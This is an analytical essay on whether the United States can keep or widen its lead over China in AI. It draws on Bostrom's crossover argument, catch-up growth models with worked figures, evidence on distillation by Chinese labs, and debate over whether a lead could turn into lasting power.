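Bostrom's main example is a project that needs a year to take its AI from human level to far beyond it, with a rival six months behind. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI reaches a "crossover point" and begins to drive most of its own improvement. The rest takes only three months, so the leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches its own crossover in month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable competing projects and establish a *singleton*, a single authority that can solve all the world's major coordination problems. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI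 or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

In this example, the leader finishes before its rival reaches the crossover if its lead is longer than the fast final stretch, which lasts three months. China's average lag of seven months would be long enough, but the 2.7 months by which DeepSeek-R1 trailed would not. Nobody knows how long the final stretch would last. If it lasted two years, a rival seven months behind would be in it alongside the leader for 17 months.

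*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, applies the idea to the United States and China. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thinks China is still in the race to build it.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. It steals American methods and finished models but never quite catches up. According to the project, small differences in how strictly the US government enforces chip controls could decide which country completely dominates the future in such a world.

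The AI Futures Project thinks America's lead rests on compute, which China cannot copy. It doesn't expect secret methods to sustain the lead, because they leak too easily between companies.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's help with research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. A month later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, said developers were increasingly using AI to speed up work on new models. Anthropic sells such AI, so its claim alone is weak evidence.

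If AI were already making research much faster, the best scores should be rising faster too. The best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 7.6 points between July 2025 and January 2026 and by 7.4 points between January and July 2026, which shows no clear acceleration. AI may still be contributing a lot, because progress might have slowed without it, and the index does not cover models that companies have not released. Two half-years is also a short period for detecting a change in the rate of progress.

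The possible speed-up is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project imagines that AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as productive as the best human researchers. In its model, progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the number of chips available for experiments stays the same. In support, the project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. The factor of 25 is a model's estimate for a situation nobody has observed, but the chip bottleneck is real, and DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals already complain about it.

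A company with more compute can run more copies of its best AI on its own research. Epoch AI points out that the gap could therefore widen even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. But Anthropic says that Chinese developers also use American models as research tools. The leader's advantage then comes from having more chips to run those models, and from any better models it has not yet released.

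### A simple model of a follower

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) argues that educated managers and farmers adopt new techniques sooner. In one of its two models, users adopt every technique after a fixed delay. In the other, they close a fixed share of the gap each year, so they learn faster the further behind they are. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) extends the second model to countries and adds the progress a follower makes on its own.

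A simplified version works with points on a capability index. The leader gains g points a year. The follower gains r points a year unaided, plus k times the gap, G, by learning from the leader. Each year the gap therefore changes by

g − r − kG.

It stops changing when the follower improves as fast as the leader, which happens at

G = (g − r) / k.

Epoch AI's figure for the frontier gives g = 14. The values r = 7 and k = 0.875 are assumptions, chosen so that the gap settles at 8 points, close to the usual gap in the first half of 2026. The leader gains 8 points in about seven months. Once the gap settles, the follower also gains 14 points a year, half from its own work and half from learning.

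If AI doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year and changes nothing else, the gap settles at 24 points, three times its previous size. At the new pace, that is a lag of about ten months, only 50% longer than before. If the leader's pace stays at 14 but the follower can no longer learn from the leader, k is zero and the gap grows by 7 points a year without limit.

The measured gap alone cannot confirm these values, because many other pairs of r and k also give 8 points. The table compares three such pairs, all assumed.

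| r | k | Gap at g = 14 | Gap at g = 28 | Lag at g = 28 | Yearly growth in the gap at g = 14 without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 8 points | 16 points | 7 months | 14 points |
| 7 | 0.875 | 8 points | 24 points | 10 months | 7 points |
| 12 | 0.25 | 8 points | 64 points | 27 months | 2 points |

The follower in the first row does no useful research of its own and learns everything from the leader. Its lag therefore stays the same when the leader speeds up, but it would make no progress if it lost access to the leader's work. The follower in the last row would lose little without that access, but it would fall furthest behind if AI sped up the leader's research and not its own.

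The record of catching up fits all three rows. It shows that Chinese developers can keep up with a leader moving at today's pace, but not how well they would keep up with a much faster one. Even after the leader sped up, it would take time to tell which row was right. A year after its pace doubled, the three gaps would be about 15, 17 and 20 points, which differ by little more than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

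Evidence of what happens when one channel closes would help more. ByteDance admitted that it fell behind after giving up distillation, which suggests that learning from rivals matters. The Institute for Progress estimates that the lag would double from 6.5 to 13 months without distillation. That corresponds to halving k in this model, which would raise the gap to 16 points, or almost 14 months, with r at 7. The similar results do not validate either calculation, since the model uses assumed values and the Institute's estimate rests on thin evidence.

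### A constant lag and a growing lead

The follower's own research might also speed up. If AI doubled both g and r, the gap in the middle row would double, settling at 16 points, but the lag would still be about seven months. Measuring the lead only in months would therefore miss the increase in the leader's capability advantage.

Nelson and Phelps's other model, which has a fixed delay, makes the reason clear. If the follower is always seven months behind, the gap is whatever the leader has gained in the past seven months. That is 8 points if the leader gains 14 points a year, 16 if it gains 28, and 33 if it gains 56. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

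The AI Futures Project's scenario can combine a short Chinese lag with the possibility of total American domination because research moves much faster in it. If research ran 25 times as fast as before, a lag of three to six months would equal roughly six to twelve years of progress at the old pace.

Conversely, if the leader's pace fell to 7 points a year, a seven-month lag would amount to only 4 points. The practical value of a point also depends on the task.

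### When a gap becomes too wide to close

In the simple model, a follower learns faster the further behind it is. That is hard to believe for very large gaps, and Benhabib and Spiegel also studied a version in which learning can add only a certain amount to the follower's growth, however far behind it is.

Suppose the ceiling is 14 points a year and the follower gains 7 points unaided. The follower can then improve by at most 21 points a year. It can keep up with a leader that gains 14 points, but a leader that gains 28 will pull away by at least 7 points a year for as long as those rates last. Without the ceiling, the same acceleration only lengthened the lag from seven months to ten. Bostrom's point about the cyclist amounts to a claim that such a ceiling exists, or even that learning slows down when the follower is far behind.

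Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the one with a ceiling fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of those fell further behind over the next 35 years. But by 1995 only four countries were below the threshold, even though it had risen to 1.95 years.

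The study is an early draft. Countries with very little schooling are also a poor comparison for DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose engineers clearly understand American research. A chip shortage is more likely to limit them, since it could stop them from using methods they understand.

Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, the widest gap so far, but R1 was less than three months behind the leading American models when it came out. This is good evidence that followers can close gaps of the size seen since 2023. It provides little evidence about whether they could close a gap of several years' worth of progress, which could open quickly if AI development accelerated.

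A leader could also try to stop followers from learning. The AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would quit if security were so strict that their employer isolated them on a military base and took away their phones. Tighter secrecy could therefore reduce g as well as k. An AI that did most of the research would remove much of this problem, since it could keep working in isolation. The leaks that have helped Chinese developers might then stop just as the leader sped up.

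### Whether a follower can overtake

In the simple model, a follower cannot overtake the leader just by learning from it, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. To overtake it, the follower must make faster progress on its own than the leader does, so r must be greater than g. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion without equations. It thinks only faster innovation gives a developer with less compute a chance of passing the frontier, while copying methods and training on rivals' outputs mainly help it catch up.

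Learning from the leader still makes overtaking easier. A follower that starts 8 points behind and gains 16 points a year on its own, against the leader's 14, would take four years to draw level. If it also learned from the leader, with k at 0.875, it would take about 21 months.

Several Chinese developers worry that imitation has become a substitute for original work. Six months before DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng warned that China could "forever be a follower." Tang Jie of Z.ai says that Chinese research has made AI models more efficient without developing the principles behind them, according to AI Under Heaven. He has also said that the gap with the United States may actually be widening.

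Zhang Yiming went further and banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling any model made by another company. Reports differ on his motive, though both accounts could be true. The Information said he wanted to avoid angering the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported his view that distillation merely reproduces what Claude can already do. ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before 2023 and then banned distilling closed models, so the new rule extended an existing policy. In the model's terms, the company is giving up some of k in the hope of raising r.

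Other developers have strong reasons to continue. A company short of chips can let a rival risk trying something new and then copy what works. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that laboratories distilled Claude "just to be fast" in a fiercely competitive market. The Communist Party's theory magazine, *Qiushi*, defended distillation in August 2026 as a legitimate technical practice, although the party's five-year plan calls for technological self-reliance. AI Under Heaven suggests that Beijing may accept dependence now to become independent later.

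Benhabib and Spiegel's equations show when that plan could work. The gain from copying shrinks as the gap closes, while the gain from original research does not. Suppose that a given amount of effort raises the follower's productivity by 1 per cent if spent on original research, and by 4 per cent of the gap if spent on copying. Copying then raises productivity more while the leader is more than 25 per cent ahead, and original research does so after that, so it makes sense to start by copying. But a follower that only copies never closes the gap completely. If its gap settles above 25 per cent, copying will always look like the better choice and the follower will never move on to original research, which is the outcome Liang warned about.

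There is a good case that Chinese companies are not caught in it. DeepSeek, for example, invented both R1's training algorithm and its compressed attention. Time may also help China. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI does not take over research before then.

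Copying an American AI could also help China catch up. AI Under Heaven argues that if a Chinese laboratory distilled an American system capable of improving itself, Beijing would never need to copy again. That seems too strong, because distillation usually passes on only part of the original model's ability. Stealing the weights would give China the whole system, but China has fewer chips to run it on, so the copy would probably improve more slowly than the original.

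A follower can therefore overtake the leader, but so far Chinese models have done so only in particular skills, not in general capability. From R1 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose more slowly than the best American one, even though Chinese developers were learning from American companies.

### From a lead to lasting power

A permanent lead is different from a winner-take-all outcome. The United States could stay seven months ahead forever while China remained rich and well armed, with AI that could do nearly everything American AI could. The Soviet Union never caught up in microchips but was still a superpower for decades. In Bostrom's example, by contrast, the leader needs to be ahead only once, for a few months at the right time, to take over. A short lag is evidence against a large and lasting difference in ability, but it would not prevent such a takeover.

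Anthropic expects the first kind of outcome more than the second, arguing that an advantage in compute leads to better methods and then to a "durable lead" in AI. But it objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won. It also concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster and more widely in its economy and government, so even a permanent lead in model quality would not settle the competition.

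To take everything, a leader must turn better AI into economic or military power faster than others can react. KatjaGrace estimates in a post that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano adds in the comments that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. A company that spent $100 billion a year could reach the same output by becoming 100 times as productive, so today's largest developers would need a smaller gain, though still a large one.

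Another commenter replies that a project need not outproduce the world if it can take control of something smaller, such as the armies of the main powers. Christiano doubts that theft or force would favour the AI company. He thinks others would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs. He agrees with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

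The American atomic monopoly shows that a leader may also choose not to use its advantage. The United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did, and did not try to conquer the country. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post disagree about whether it could have succeeded. One thinks early attacks on Soviet cities might have led to American domination of the world. Another points out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities.

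Followers can do more than copy. Bostrom expects powerful states to try to obtain a foreign project by spying, theft, threats or conquest, and perhaps to destroy it if they fail. China has nuclear weapons, and an American lead in AI would not by itself disable them. To gain lasting control, an American leader in AI would have to disable them or make sure that China didn't recognise the danger in time. Benchmark results and the history of distillation don't show whether AI could do either.

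### How perceptions drive policy

Governments will act on their beliefs about the gap long before anyone can test these premises. Qian argues that American fears persist even though measurements consistently put Chinese models months behind. She traces these fears to six popular beliefs about China's strengths in talent, electricity, data, commercial use, open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. In her view, people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and single examples for general patterns.

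China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. This limits the advantage it gives China in AI. China also has no clear advantage in training data. Only about 1.1 per cent of the web's content is in Chinese, and large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their content. Chinese and American companies therefore train their base models on largely the same text.

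Talent is a more serious strength for China, though Qian thinks it would make little difference during a temporary American slowdown. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories paid roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Researchers in the United States therefore seem unlikely to return to China suddenly.

Qian concludes that the fear of China is more a psychological problem than a capability problem. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. Her corrections on electricity and data are convincing. Her psychological diagnosis is harder to test, and it overlooks a reason for wanting a larger lead that has nothing to do with panic. In Bostrom's example, the leader needs a lead longer than the final stretch to finish before the rival reaches the crossover.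 Nobody knows how long that stretch would be, so someone who accepts the example could know exactly how far behind China is and still want a larger lead.

But uncertainty of this kind has no natural limit, which supports Qian's worry about policy. Anthropic suggests that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and in its favourable scenario for that year, the lead is still growing.
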